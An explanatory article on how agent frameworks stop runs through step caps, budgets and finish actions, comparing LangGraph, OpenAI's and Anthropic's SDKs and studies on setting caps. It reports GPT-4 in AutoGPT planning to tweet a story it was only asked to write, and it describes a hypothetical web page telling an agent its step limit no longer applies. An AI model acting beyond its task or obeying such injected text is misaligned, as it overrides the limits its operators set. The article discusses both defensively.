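# Step limits, budgets and finish actions: how agent frameworks end a run, and what goes wrong

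## How an agent run works and the ways it can end

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many stages instead of in a single answer. The model only takes in a text request and returns a text reply. The agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold, is the software around the model. It sends the requests, runs the programs specified in the replies, and decides after each reply whether to continue. A run begins with the request that starts the agent and ends when the framework returns control to whoever started it.

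An agent run has no natural end, unlike a chatbot exchange, which ends when the model answers the question. The developer therefore has to provide a way for the run to stop. Most frameworks rely on a maximum number of rounds, a limit on money or computation, and a signal the model can send to end the run itself.

### The loop

The framework keeps a list of messages, which starts with standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's task. It sends this list to the model. The model may reply with a tool call, which is a request to run a program or function, such as a web search or a file edit. If it does, the framework runs the tool and adds the result to the list. It then sends the whole list back, because the model keeps no memory between requests, and the cycle repeats.

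A person can do the framework's job by hand. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer with the username stevenic copied out the instructions that an early agent called AutoGPT sent to the model GPT-4, and spent a night passing the messages back and forth himself. The task was to write a short story about flowers. GPT-4 first replied with a plan and one command, a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings. The next request contained the search result, a list of rose colours and what they stand for, followed by an instruction to choose the next command. GPT-4 replied with a command to start a second agent that would think up story ideas. An agent run consists of exchanges like these, which a framework handles in seconds and without a person reading along.

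In pseudocode the loop takes about ten lines:

```
messages = [instructions, tools, task];  steps = 0;  spent = 0
repeat:
    if steps == step_cap:                       return "step cap reached"
    if spent + max_cost(next request) > budget: return "budget reached"
    reply = call_model(messages)
    steps = steps + 1;  spent = spent + cost(reply)
    add reply to messages
    if reply is a finish action:                return "finished"
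    for each tool call in reply:
        add run_tool(tool call) to messages
```

The natural unit of a run is the step, which is one pass through the loop, made up of one model call and the tool calls that follow from it. Frameworks use other names for it and sometimes count other things.

The loop can end through a finish action, a step cap or a budget. A finish action is the model's signal to end its own run, and it may be a special tool call, a marker in the text, or simply a reply with no tool call. The step cap is a fixed maximum number of steps. The budget is a maximum amount of money, time or tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill a model's input and output). The budget line in the pseudocode follows the method in OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026). Before each request, the program sets aside the most that the response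 could cost, and it stops if the balance will not cover that amount. A cut-off is an end imposed by a cap or budget rather than chosen by the agent. The text in quotation marks after each "return" is the end reason, which records why the run ended.

The last line of the loop matters most when bounding a run, because that is where the agent affects the world. Some tool calls, such as searching the web or reading a file, only fetch information. Others, such as writing a file, deleting a file or sending a tweet, have a side effect, which is a change outside the agent's own conversation. The list that stevenic copied included all of these commands. GPT-4's plan for the flower story ended with a tweet of the finished story and a cover image, though the task was only to write the story.

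The position of the checks also matters. If they are at the top of the loop, the tool calls from the last permitted step still run, but the loop ends before the model can read their results. If one of those calls was a payment that failed, the agent can't respond to the failure.

Real frameworks keep this basic cycle and add detail. *Running agents*, part of OpenAI's Agents SDK documentation, describes it in five stages: call the model, inspect the output, run any tool calls and continue, switch to another agent if the model has handed the task over, and return a result once there is a final answer with no tool work left. OpenAI classes a run that reaches its maximum number of turns as a failure, along with tool errors. It classes waiting for a person's approval as an expected pause, after which the developer should resume the run from the same state.

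Runs also end in ways the pseudocode leaves out. GitHub lists four for the autopilot mode of Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent: the agent determines that the task is complete, a problem prevents further progress, the user presses Ctrl+C, or the run reaches its maximum number of continuations, if the user has set one.

### Why the loop has no guaranteed end of its own

To prove that a loop must end, programmers find a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and never drops below zero. In a loop that works through ten files, that number is the count of files left. Without the two limit checks in the pseudocode, the agent loop has no such number. The message list only grows, and the loop ends only if the model replies with a finish action, which no language model is guaranteed to do.

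A model may never finish a run on its own, because its chance of finishing can shrink as the run goes on. The model produces each reply from the messages so far, and if those messages are full of the same failed search, the most likely next reply can be that search again. If the chance of finishing shrinks so fast that the chances at successive steps add up to a finite sum, there is a nonzero probability that the run never ends. If every reply instead had the same independent chance *p* of being a finish action, the model would finish sooner or later. The probability that a run is still going after *n* steps would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so with *p* at 5 percent, about 8 percent of runs would pass 50 steps and fewer than 1 percent would pass 100.

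A step cap guarantees that the loop stops, because `step_cap − steps` falls by one with every model call and the loop ends at zero, whatever the model has produced. A budget gives the same guarantee if every call uses at least some minimum amount *m*, since a budget *B* then allows at most *B*/*m* calls. Both guarantees assume that each step finishes. A tool that hangs keeps the run in one step, where neither counter changes, and only a time limit will end the run.

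Only a hard limit ensures that a run ends, yet it is often optional. Copilot CLI's continuation limit applies only if someone sets it. Docker's *Budget* says that developers can cap the money, tokens or working time of a run in Docker's agent software, but that runs have no budget by default.

### AutoGPT, the first widely used example

AutoGPT introduced this loop to a wide audience. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded it to GitHub on March 30, 2023, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). By the time that article appeared two weeks later, many developers had made their own versions. AutoGPT had some form of every stopping device in the pseudocode, and a person could also stop the run.

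AutoGPT's documentation page *Agents* divides each step into two methods: `propose_action`, which gets the model's next action, and `execute`, which carries it out. By default, AutoGPT asked the user for permission before it acted, so at any step the user could see the proposed action and decide to end the run.

Continuous mode removed that check. In AutoGPT's user guide, the developers advise against using the mode, calling it potentially dangerous and warning that it "may cause your AI to run forever" or take actions the user would not normally authorize. According to the guide, the user can stop such a run from outside by pressing Ctrl+C or by setting an optional step cap. The cap is set with `--continuous-limit` followed by a whole number, which limits how many times the agent runs in continuous mode. When a run terminates, AutoGPT saves the agent's state so that the user can resume it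 later.

AutoGPT's finish action was a command. In the prompt that stevenic copied, it was the last of twenty commands, was called "Task Complete (Shutdown)", and took a reason as its argument. Later versions call it `finish`. AutoGPT's *Built-in Components* lists it under a component for letting an agent finish, and describes it as the command for a completed task.

The spending budget is in the same component, but it differs from the budget in the pseudocode. According to the documentation, the framework puts budget constraints in the model's instructions, tells the model how much money remains, and warns it when the balance is low. The documentation doesn't list a forced stop at zero. This kind of budget works only if the model responds to the warning with `finish`, so it can't serve as a backup when the model fails to use that action. The hard limit was the money in the user's OpenAI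 account. One user wrote in *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (The New Atlantis) that the agent keeps going until it completes the task or the account runs out of money.

That was a practical worry in the spring of 2023. Every step required a paid request to OpenAI, and Kahn reported that agents running in continuous loops could quickly run up large bills. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told him that accidental charges were the most immediate risk of these systems, ahead of the cyberattacks and misinformation the article also discussed.

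Much of the money went on repetition. A New York Times article of June 2023, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *How could AI destroy humanity?*, said of AutoGPT and similar systems that "They tend to get stuck in endless loops". An early user wrote on the site Thought Eddies that he had asked AutoGPT to find a simple, healthy recipe and save it to a file. It opened a recipe website, failed to extract a recipe, and searched the same site several more times. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver who was building a similar agent, explained in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* that such agents could not recognise when they were repeating something they had already done. His own agent had set out to research the market for waterproof shoes but strayed onto shoelaces.

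These reports are anecdotes and journalists' summaries about agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none of them gives a rate. But they agree with one another, and AutoGPT's developers evidently saw the problem too, because they added a component called Watchdog that checks whether the agent is looping. Its listed response is to switch the agent to a "smart mode", and it has no function for ending the run.

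AutoGPT's developers no longer actively maintain this original program, which they now call AutoGPT Classic. Their current platform meters agents in credits. Version 0.5.0 added a "Stop" function for runs. *Refreshed marketplace, usage monitor, and personalized prompts* (AutoGPT, 2026) announced a usage monitor, and a few months later AutoGPT (2026) added a prompt to buy more credits when they run out.

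### What makes caps and budgets blunt

Step caps and budgets are blunt because the framework decides whether to stop a run by comparing the amount used with a limit, and neither number measures progress on the task. Under the same limit, a run that is about to finish is stopped at the same count as one that is stuck in a loop.

Suppose the step cap is 20. One agent has used its 20 steps to find a recipe, check it and convert the quantities, and needs one more step to save the file. Another has opened the same useless web page 20 times. The framework ends both runs with the same end reason. Raising the cap to 40 would let the first agent finish, but it would also let the second waste twice as many steps.

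Steps also vary in how much work they do. AutoGPT's early command list included "Do Nothing", and stevenic noticed that GPT-4 sometimes chose it. Such a step would count toward a limit just as much as one that completed the task. He also found that most of the calls from one agent to another served no purpose, and removing them from his own version cut the number of model calls roughly in half. A limit that was more than enough for his version could have been too low for the original on the same task.

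A step cap also stops a run regardless of what the agent is in the middle of doing. Early AutoGPT issued one command per step and had separate commands for deleting a file and writing one. If an agent replaces a file by deleting the old version and then writing the new one, neither version exists between the two steps. If the cap ends the run there, the user loses the file. Stopping one step earlier or one step later would have been harmless.

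Unlike a limit, a finish action can reflect how far the work has got, because the model produces it from the whole record of the run. But the action can be wrong, or the model may never produce it. In AutoGPT's default mode, a person approved each action. That person could judge the work and could always stop the run, but had to sit through every step. Without that person, only the limit is certain to stop the run, and it takes no account of the work.

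A run can go wrong in several ways. An agent can loop, repeating itself until a limit ends the run and the money has been spent. It can declare the run finished while required work remains that it could still do (premature stopping), or carry on after its own observations show that it cannot make progress alone (over-persistence). A cut-off can also interrupt a series of actions with side effects, leaving files or outside systems in a state that nobody intended.

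## Capping the number of steps: what each framework counts

A cap of 25 allows 25 model calls in OpenAI's Agents SDK, but only 12 in a standard agent built with LangGraph. OpenAI's SDK counts only model calls, while LangGraph counts each model call as one step and the tool calls that follow it as another. A developer who keeps the same cap when moving an agent from one framework to the other, or copies a cap from a tutorial, can therefore halve the length of a run.

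Besides the unit, a developer needs to know the cap's default value and its scope, meaning the stretch of work that shares one count. Some frameworks start a new count with each user message, some keep a separate count for each agent, and several have no cap unless the developer sets one.

### LangGraph counts rounds of graph execution

In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, the developer defines an agent as a graph. The nodes are functions that do work such as calling a model or running tools, and the edges determine which node runs next. A simple agent alternates between a model node and a tool node until the model's reply contains no tool call.

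LangGraph's step limit is called `recursion_limit` in Python and `recursionLimit` in JavaScript. LangChain's *Graph API overview* defines it as the maximum number of "super-steps" in one run. In each super-step, LangGraph runs all nodes that have received input and waits for them to finish before starting the next super-step. The run ends when no node is active and no messages are in transit between nodes.

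Nodes that run in parallel share a round. An older Python guide, LangChain's *How to control graph recursion limit*, gives an example. Node A leads to B and C, which run in parallel, and both lead to D, so the graph takes three rounds. It raises an error with a limit of 3 and finishes with a limit of 4, which means the limit has to be one higher than the number of rounds needed.

The counter is a poor guide to cost because parallel work shares a round. LangGraph's `Send` feature runs the same node in parallel, once for each item in a list. If the node calls a model and the list has 100 items, the run makes 100 model calls but the counter goes up by one. A node can also contain its own loop, and all of that loop's iterations fall within one round.

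Branches of unequal length can add model calls without adding rounds. In Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think*, node A starts two branches, one with a single node and one with two, and both lead to node C. The branches reach C in different rounds, so C runs twice. A "join edge" makes C wait for both branches, so it runs only once, but the graph takes four rounds either way. If C calls a model, the graph without the join edge makes one more call.

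A subgraph, which is a graph used as a node inside another, keeps its own count. When the two-node branch in that example becomes a subgraph, the parent graph needs only three rounds: A, then the short branch alongside the entire subgraph, then C. The subgraph's two rounds are counted separately. Moving work into subgraphs therefore lowers the parent's count without reducing the work.

### How many model calls fit under a LangGraph limit

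The relation between rounds and model calls puzzled a developer called nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread of April 2026 on LangChain's forum. The agent had a limit of 50, yet one successful run had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls. Another user, pawel-twardziak, worked out from the source code that the run had taken about 33 to 35 rounds, because all the tools requested in one reply run in the same round. He gave a formula for LangChain's ready-made agent, which runs on LangGraph:

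```
rounds = 1 + BA + N × (BM + 1 + AM) + (N − 1) + AA
```

Here *N* is the number of model calls. The other letters count pieces of middleware, code that a developer inserts at set points in the loop, for instance to log messages. *BM* and *AM* count the pieces that run before and after every model call, and *BA* and *AA* count those that run once, when the agent starts and ends. The first 1 is for entering the graph, which explains the extra round in LangChain's four-node example. The term *N* − 1 counts the tool rounds, since no tools run after the final answer.

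Without such middleware, the formula comes to 2*N*, so a limit of 25 allows 12 model calls. Adding one piece of middleware before each model call raises the total to 3*N*, and the same limit then allows 8 calls. Adding a second piece after each call reduces that to 6. A developer can thus halve the number of model calls allowed by adding two logging functions, without changing the limit. Middleware that wraps the model call or the tool call adds no rounds, because it runs inside the existing node.

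LangChain also offers separate limits on model calls and on individual tool calls. In the forum thread, pawel-twardziak advised using those limits to control the agent and setting `recursionLimit` well above them to guard against runaway bugs.

### The LangGraph default

The JavaScript version defaults to 25 rounds, according to LangChain's documentation of November 2026. The Python default was also 25 until LangChain raised it in version 1.0.6. LangChain's documentation lists the new default as 1,000, but many pages still give 25.

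The old number, 25, still appears in several places. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives it, but documents a setting in `langchain-core`, a separate package that LangGraph builds on. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes 25 as LangGraph's default ceiling. LangChain's current Python troubleshooting page mentions a default limit without giving a number. Krish Naik's *When a loop will not stop*, a lesson for version 1.2, describes the default as so high that a sensible program never reaches it. That doesn't fit a limit of 25, which a standard agent exceeds once it needs 13 model calls.

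A developer can check the default limit in an installed copy of LangGraph by looking up `DEFAULT_RECURSION_LIMIT` in its configuration code. Passing an explicit limit with every run is simpler and protects the agent if the default changes in a later version.

### The OpenAI Agents SDK counts model calls

OpenAI's Agents SDK caps the number of turns with the `max_turns` parameter. One turn is one model call plus any tool calls it requests, so it matches a step as defined earlier. Three tools requested in one reply still count as one turn. The default was 10 in version 0.6.0, according to Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party reference from 2025.

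A handoff passes the conversation to another agent with its own instructions and tools. The first agent's model requests the handoff, and that model call uses a turn. According to OpenAI's description of the loop, the SDK then switches to the second agent and continues the same run, so the second agent gets only the remaining turns. If the first agent has used seven of ten turns, including the handoff, the second has three. The cap will also stop two agents that keep handing the task back to each other, because they share the count.

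A developer can instead offer the second agent to the first as a tool. The SDK then starts a nested run with its own turn limit, and the outer run counts only the turn in which its model called the tool. If both limits are 10 and the outer agent calls the inner one once per turn, they can make 110 model calls in total, 10 in the outer run and 100 in the nested runs.

OpenAI's documentation also uses "turn" to mean a user's message and everything the agents do in response. One such turn can contain many of the turns that `max_turns` counts.

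### Other frameworks

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which lets developers build on the loop of its coding agent Claude Code, also has a `max_turns` setting but defines it differently. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows an agent that repairs failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and reports success. Anthropic calls this four turns, but `max_turns` counts only the three that use tools. A cap of 2 would have stopped the agent after it read the files and before it edited anything.

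The table below covers this SDK and seven other frameworks. CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen coordinate groups of agents; AutoGen now has a successor, the Microsoft Agent Framework. Smolagents is a small library from Hugging Face, and Google ADK is Google's Agent Development Kit. OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are coding agents. The dates matter because defaults change between versions, and the 2025 values in particular need checking against the installed copy.

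| Framework | Parameter | What it counts | Default | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | `runLimit`, `threadLimit` | model calls | none unless the developer adds the limit (2025) | one run, or one whole conversation |
| Claude Agent SDK | `max_turns` | turns that use tools | none (September 2026) | one user message and the work that follows |
| CrewAI | `max_iter` | passes through an agent's loop | 20 (2025) | one agent working on one task |
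| AutoGen | `max_turns` | agents' contributions to a group conversation | none (2025) | one run of the group |
| smolagents | `max_steps` | steps | 20 (2025) | one run |
| Google ADK | `max_llm_calls` | model calls | 500 (2025) | one run, including its sub-agents |
| OpenHands | `max_iteration_per_run` | steps | 500 (2025) | one run |
| mini-SWE-agent | `step_limit` | model calls | 0, meaning no limit (2025) | one run |

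AutoGen counts in the coarsest unit of these frameworks. Its `max_turns` setting limits how many times agents contribute to the group conversation, but each contribution can include several model calls and tool calls, which are left to other settings to limit. CrewAI applies its cap to each task separately, so a group with five tasks can make 100 passes under a cap of 20.

### One task, counted three ways

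Suppose a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken. A support agent looks into the case and hands it to a refunds agent, which pays the money back. The task takes six model calls. Two of them each request three tools at once, and one makes the handoff. In the LangGraph version, both agents belong to a single graph and the handoff runs as a tool.

| Model call | What the model requests | LangGraph rounds | OpenAI turns | Tool calls |
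|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, support agent | customer record, order and delivery record | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, support agent | returns policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, support agent | handoff to the refunds agent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, refunds agent | payment record, earlier refunds and stock level | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5, refunds agent | refund payment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, refunds agent | nothing; it answers the customer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
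| **Total** | | **11** | **6** | **8** |
| **Completes under a cap of 10?** | | **no** | **yes** | **yes** |

The run completes under an OpenAI cap of 10 turns, using six. It also fits a cap of 10 tool calls, even if the framework counts the handoff as a ninth call. Under Anthropic's definition it would use five turns, because every model call except the last requests a tool.

In LangGraph, this run needs a limit of at least 12 to cover the 11 rounds and the extra one. With a limit of 10, the tenth round pays the refund. LangGraph then raises its error before the sixth model call, so the customer gets the money but no answer.

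The design of the graph affects whether the run hits the limit. If the support agent's model node sends the work directly to the refunds agent, without a tool round for the handoff, the total falls to 10 rounds. The run still fails, because 10 rounds require a limit of 11. If each agent is a subgraph, the parent graph uses two rounds, the support agent six and the refunds agent five. Each graph stays under its own limit of 10, and the run completes with the same model calls and tool calls as before.

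The counts also depend on how many tools the model calls per turn. If it made the six lookups in calls 1 and 4 one at a time, the task would still take eight tool calls, but it would need ten model calls and 19 LangGraph rounds. It would finish on the last of the 10 turns in the OpenAI allowance. If the support agent instead fetched three policy documents in call 2, the number of tool calls would rise to 10, while the turns and rounds would stay the same.

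### Scope: when the count starts again

Most of these caps apply to a single run. LangGraph counts the rounds of one run, and OpenAI's `max_turns` applies to one call to its `Runner`, the part of the SDK that executes the loop. When the user sends a follow-up message, the application calls the `Runner` again and the count restarts from zero, even if the SDK has saved the conversation. A user who sends 20 messages to an agent with a cap of 10 can cause up to 200 model calls.

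To limit a whole conversation, the developer needs a counter that persists across runs. LangChain provides this with `threadLimit`. In LangGraph, the developer can keep a counter in the graph's state, the shared data that nodes read and update, and save it in checkpoints. A counter stored in an `UntrackedValue` field would start over on each resume, because LangGraph never writes that type of field to a checkpoint.

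When a LangGraph run hits its limit, the developer can resume it from its last checkpoint, as pawel-twardziak showed with a new limit of 200. The resumed run gets a fresh allowance of steps, so a script that automatically resumes a stopped run five times allows six times as many steps as the cap. AutoGen also resets its turn count to zero when a group resumes, but keeps what the agents know.

When a run in the OpenAI Agents SDK pauses for human approval, OpenAI advises developers to resume that run instead of starting a new one, so that the turn count stays consistent. If the developer passes the approval along as a new user message, the agent gets a new set of turns.

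In the Claude Agent SDK, if a user's message is queued when the agent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code starts a new turn for the message and restarts the count. An application that keeps sending messages to a working agent therefore can't rely on `max_turns` to limit the total number of turns.

A retry may not add to the count. After an interruption or an error, LangGraph runs the affected node again from the beginning, within the same round. If the node had already called a model, it repeats that call at additional cost. The round counter limits how far the graph advances, so repeated attempts at one node need a separate limit.

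### When the configured cap is not the one in force

A limit's scope also depends on where the developer sets it. LangGraph accepts a limit when a run starts, or as a default attached to the graph. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment* (October 2025), rkauf reported that a limit of 100 attached to a graph worked locally, but the hosted version still stopped at 25. LangGraph also reads a default from the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_DEFAULT_RECURSION_LIMIT`, but rkauf found that the hosted version ignored this too, and that the limit had to be sent with the request that started the run.

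Another developer described the same symptom in *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error “Recursion limit of 25 reached*. A reply suggested that the software starting the run was supplying its own value, but the developer searched the code of one likely source and found nothing. These are two individual reports, and neither establishes the cause. The problem was visible in both cases because the limit that applied was lower than the one the developer had set. A cap that is higher than intended produces no error until a runaway agent reaches it.

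LangChain's `RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR` can give developers a higher limit than they requested. The component that uses it rejects any requested limit below 25, such as 10, and falls back to the next setting or the default.

A short test shows which limit is actually in force. Krish Naik's lesson uses a graph whose only node adds one to a number and leads back to itself, so it never finishes on its own. With a limit of 5, it should stop almost at once. Running such a graph through the same server and settings as the real agent checks that the limit reaches the graph. The node makes no model calls, so the test costs almost nothing even if the limit fails.

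### Why the framework has to keep the count

A model told to stop after ten steps may miscount. It has no memory between requests, so it has to work out the count each time from the messages it receives, and those may be incomplete. OpenAI's documentation has an example filter that sends the model only the last five items of the conversation, and the Claude Agent SDK automatically condenses long conversations. After either change, a model that counts the visible steps will undercount.

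Some frameworks count things that don't appear even in a complete conversation, so a model can't reconstruct the count from the conversation alone. In nirgi's run, the model and its tools produced 77 messages in fewer than 50 rounds. LangGraph's middleware can use up rounds without adding any messages.

Tool results are another source of error, because they enter the same conversation as the instructions. A web page could contain a sentence saying that the step limit no longer applies, and the model might act on it. That sentence can't change a number held in the framework's own memory. For the same reason, the counter shouldn't be in a file that the agent's tools can edit.

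Even with the correct step count, a model may fail to stop on its own, which is why the cap exists.

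## Choosing how many steps to allow

A developer can set a step cap from logs of earlier runs. If an agent's successful runs nearly always end within 60 steps, a run still going at step 100 will probably fail. To find where extra steps stop helping, the developer needs to know how many steps each logged run took and whether it succeeded.

### Steps per success

Let *T* be the step at which a run would succeed if nothing stopped it, with *T* infinite if the run would never succeed. Let *F*(*N*) be the share of runs that succeed under a cap of *N* steps, meaning those with *T* ≤ *N*. Each run uses the smaller of *T* and *N* steps, so the average number of steps per run is E[min(*T*, *N*)]. We can also calculate this average step by step, because only runs that have not yet succeeded continue to the next step.

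A thousand attempts use 1,000 × E[min(*T*, *N*)] steps and produce 1,000 × *F*(*N*) successes. Dividing one by the other gives the cost of a success:

```
steps per attempt = E[min(T, N)] = (1 − F(0)) + (1 − F(1)) + ... + (1 − F(N − 1))
steps per success = E[min(T, N)] / F(N)
```

In a hypothetical example, 60% of an agent's runs succeed at step 20, 20% succeed at step 60, and 20% never succeed. With a cap of 60 steps, the first group uses 20 steps per run and the other runs use 60, so the average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 steps.

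| Cap | Runs that succeed | Steps per attempt | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 20 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 80% | 36 | 45 |
| 100 | 80% | 44 | 55 |

A cap of 100 is worse than a cap of 60 because it uses more steps per attempt and per success and solves nothing extra. A cap of 20 uses the fewest steps per success but gives up on a quarter of the runs that could have succeeded. Raising it to 60 adds 16 steps and 0.2 successes per attempt, or 80 steps for each extra success. Raising the cap is worthwhile if a solved task is worth more than those 80 steps, not just the average of 45 steps per success at a cap of 60.

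In real logs, *T* should be the step at which a successful run ended, which may be later than the step at which the answer became correct. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) found that coding agents often keep working after their code is correct. Some failed runs end early with a wrong answer, so only the steps they took should be counted. The developer also has to convert the result into the framework's unit. For example, a cap of 60 model calls corresponds to a LangGraph limit of 120 for LangChain's ready-made agent without middleware.

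### What the logs can hide

The calculation assumes that new runs will resemble the logged ones, which may not hold if the model changes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, reports a median of 33 steps per run for GPT-6 Astra and 160 for Claude Opus 5.5, although their scores were close (63.7 and 67.3). Three quarters of the GPT-6 Astra runs took 44 steps or fewer, so a cap of 100 would seem generous to someone using that model's logs. The same cap would stop most of the Claude runs, three quarters of which took at least 128 steps.

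Logs gathered under a cap also leave out successes that would have come later. If a run reached a cap of 100 steps, we know only that *T* is greater than 100. Counting that run as one that would never succeed makes a higher cap look useless. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 44.5% of tasks within 100 steps, 59.5% within 150 and 76.5% within 200. Even at 200 steps, 14.5% of runs exceeded the limit.

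A longer limit doesn't always reveal more successes. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna 60 calls on four programming tasks that it had failed in every 30-call attempt. It succeeded once in 20 new runs, at call 17, so the extra 30 calls produced no successes. With so few runs, the true rate of success after call 30 could be as high as about 14%.

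Published logs can have a worse gap. *TurnCost* (2026) describes a public collection of agent runs whose compilers removed every run that reached its step limit. A developer who estimated *F* from that collection would overstate the success rate and miss the longest runs. The safest approach is to run a sample of real tasks under a cap well above any limit the developer might choose, record why each run ended, and repeat this when the model or the tools change.

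### Gao and Peng's test of turn limits

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested caps derived from logs in this way. They gave a coding agent 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which hidden tests check the agent's fix. They first ran three models without a cap, then set each model's cap at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the steps its uncapped runs took. For Claude 4 Sonnet, those caps were 44, 52 and 64 steps. After every step, the framework showed the model how many steps remained.

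They also tried extending the limit on demand. The agent started with a lower cap, and if it used up those steps without finishing, the framework granted one extension to the next percentile. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost of the 100 tasks.

| Cap | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
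| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |

Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile as a fixed cap because it cut costs by 24% to 68% and changed the number of solved tasks by at most five. GPT-4.1, however, solved just as many tasks for less money with a cap at the 50th percentile. Claude 4 Sonnet solved four more tasks without the 75th-percentile cap, for an extra $138. That is about $35 per additional task, compared with an average of $6.30 per solved task under the cap.

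The extensions saved another 6% to 24% compared with starting at the higher cap. A cap doesn't make a run use all the steps it allows. A task that takes 20 steps uses 20 under a cap of 52 or 64, and an agent that wasn't told its limit would behave identically under a cap of 64 and a cap of 52 extended by 12. The saving must therefore come from how the models responded to the lower number in the reminders, or from chance. Gao and Peng instead attribute it to better allocation of steps, arguing that a high fixed cap wastes steps on easy tasks.

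The reminders also make it harder to predict a cap's effect from logs of uncapped runs. From such logs, Gao and Peng calculated that Claude 4 Sonnet would solve 24% of tasks within its 25th-percentile cap, but it solved 60% when run with that cap and reminders. At the 75th percentile, the figures were 63% and 71%. Part of the difference may come from the calculation, which counted every run over the cap as a failure, even if its files already contained a correct fix.

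Small differences in the table mean little because each task had only one run per setting. Gao and Peng repeated one case in which the agent had succeeded with an extension and failed with the equivalent fixed cap. In ten new runs of each, the agent succeeded four times with the extension and twice with the fixed cap. They also turned off prompt caching, which discounts text that a provider has already processed, so long runs look more expensive than they often are in practice.

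### Tests on newer models

Later studies also found that the limit matters, but their savings were smaller. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a cutoff based only on the step count in runs that already had a 100-step cap. The cutoff was chosen by what share of otherwise successful runs it would stop. A cutoff that stopped about 5% of them saved 10% to 12% of tokens across four models, and one that stopped 25% saved 28% to 38%. Deciding first what share of successes to lose is a practical way to set a cap when it is hard to say how many steps a solved task is worth.

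*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one limit for all software projects. In its logs of Claude Code, failed runs on the Matplotlib library averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, so a cap could separate them fairly well. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, failed runs averaged 36 turns and successful ones 31, and a cap that stopped most failures would also have stopped many successes.

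Their controller sets a separate budget for each project, at 1.25 times the 90th percentile of the turns taken by earlier successful runs. If that percentile is 40 turns, the budget is 50. When a run passes its budget, a second model reviews the agent's recent actions. If it judges the agent stuck, the controller first prompts the agent to try another approach and ends the run only if the problem returns. Repeated errors can trigger the same review before the budget runs out. Used alone, this mechanism cut the cost of Claude Code by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet 5 and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus 4.8.

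How much a higher cap helps depends on how often the current one stops a run. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, Claude Opus 5 reached a 20-step cap in 0.5% of rounds, and doubling the cap raised its success rate by 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the cap in 89.2% of rounds, and doubling it raised its success rate from 3% to 13%. However, 44.1% of Gemini's rounds still ended at the new cap. It used many of the extra steps to reread files and repeat commands, and each solved task cost $8.69.

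Agents can benefit from more steps on longer tasks. *RoadmapBench* (2026), which asks agents to carry out whole software version upgrades, found that most models gained little after 200 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 continued to improve. In one setup, however, *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) found that runs capped at 200 steps used about 2.3 times as many tokens as runs capped at 25 and solved no more tasks, though the comparison relied mostly on single trials.

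*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) varied a cap on tokens instead of steps. The share of tasks solved rose from 63.0% under the tightest cap to 82.4% under the loosest. Unlike in Gao and Peng's study, telling the agent about its cap didn't help. In two comparisons, the solve rate was 2.8 and 4.2 points lower than when the agent got a meaningless message instead. So developers can't count on reminders to make up for a tight cap.

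### Restarting or extending a run

When a run reaches its cap, the developer can extend it or start again. An extension continues the same conversation with more steps. A cold restart returns the files to their original state and begins with a fresh context, meaning an empty conversation. After *t* steps without success and with *r* steps left to spend, the chances of success are:

```
extension: (F(t + r) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))
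restart:   F(r)
```

Jain and Vedam show that restarting a run is better than extending it exactly when the restart is more likely to succeed, assuming that restarting has no overhead. In the invented example, a run that has not succeeded after 20 steps and has 40 left succeeds with probability (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.5 if extended. A restart appears to succeed with probability *F*(40) = 0.6.

That comparison is valid only if every attempt at every task has the same 60/20/20 odds. Suppose instead that 60% of the tasks always take 20 steps, 20% always take 60, and 20% are impossible. A run still going after step 20 must be on a long task or an impossible one. Restarting with 40 steps solves neither, while extending the run solves all the long ones. The overall success curve is the same under both assumptions, so the developer needs logs of several attempts at the same task to tell which one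 holds.

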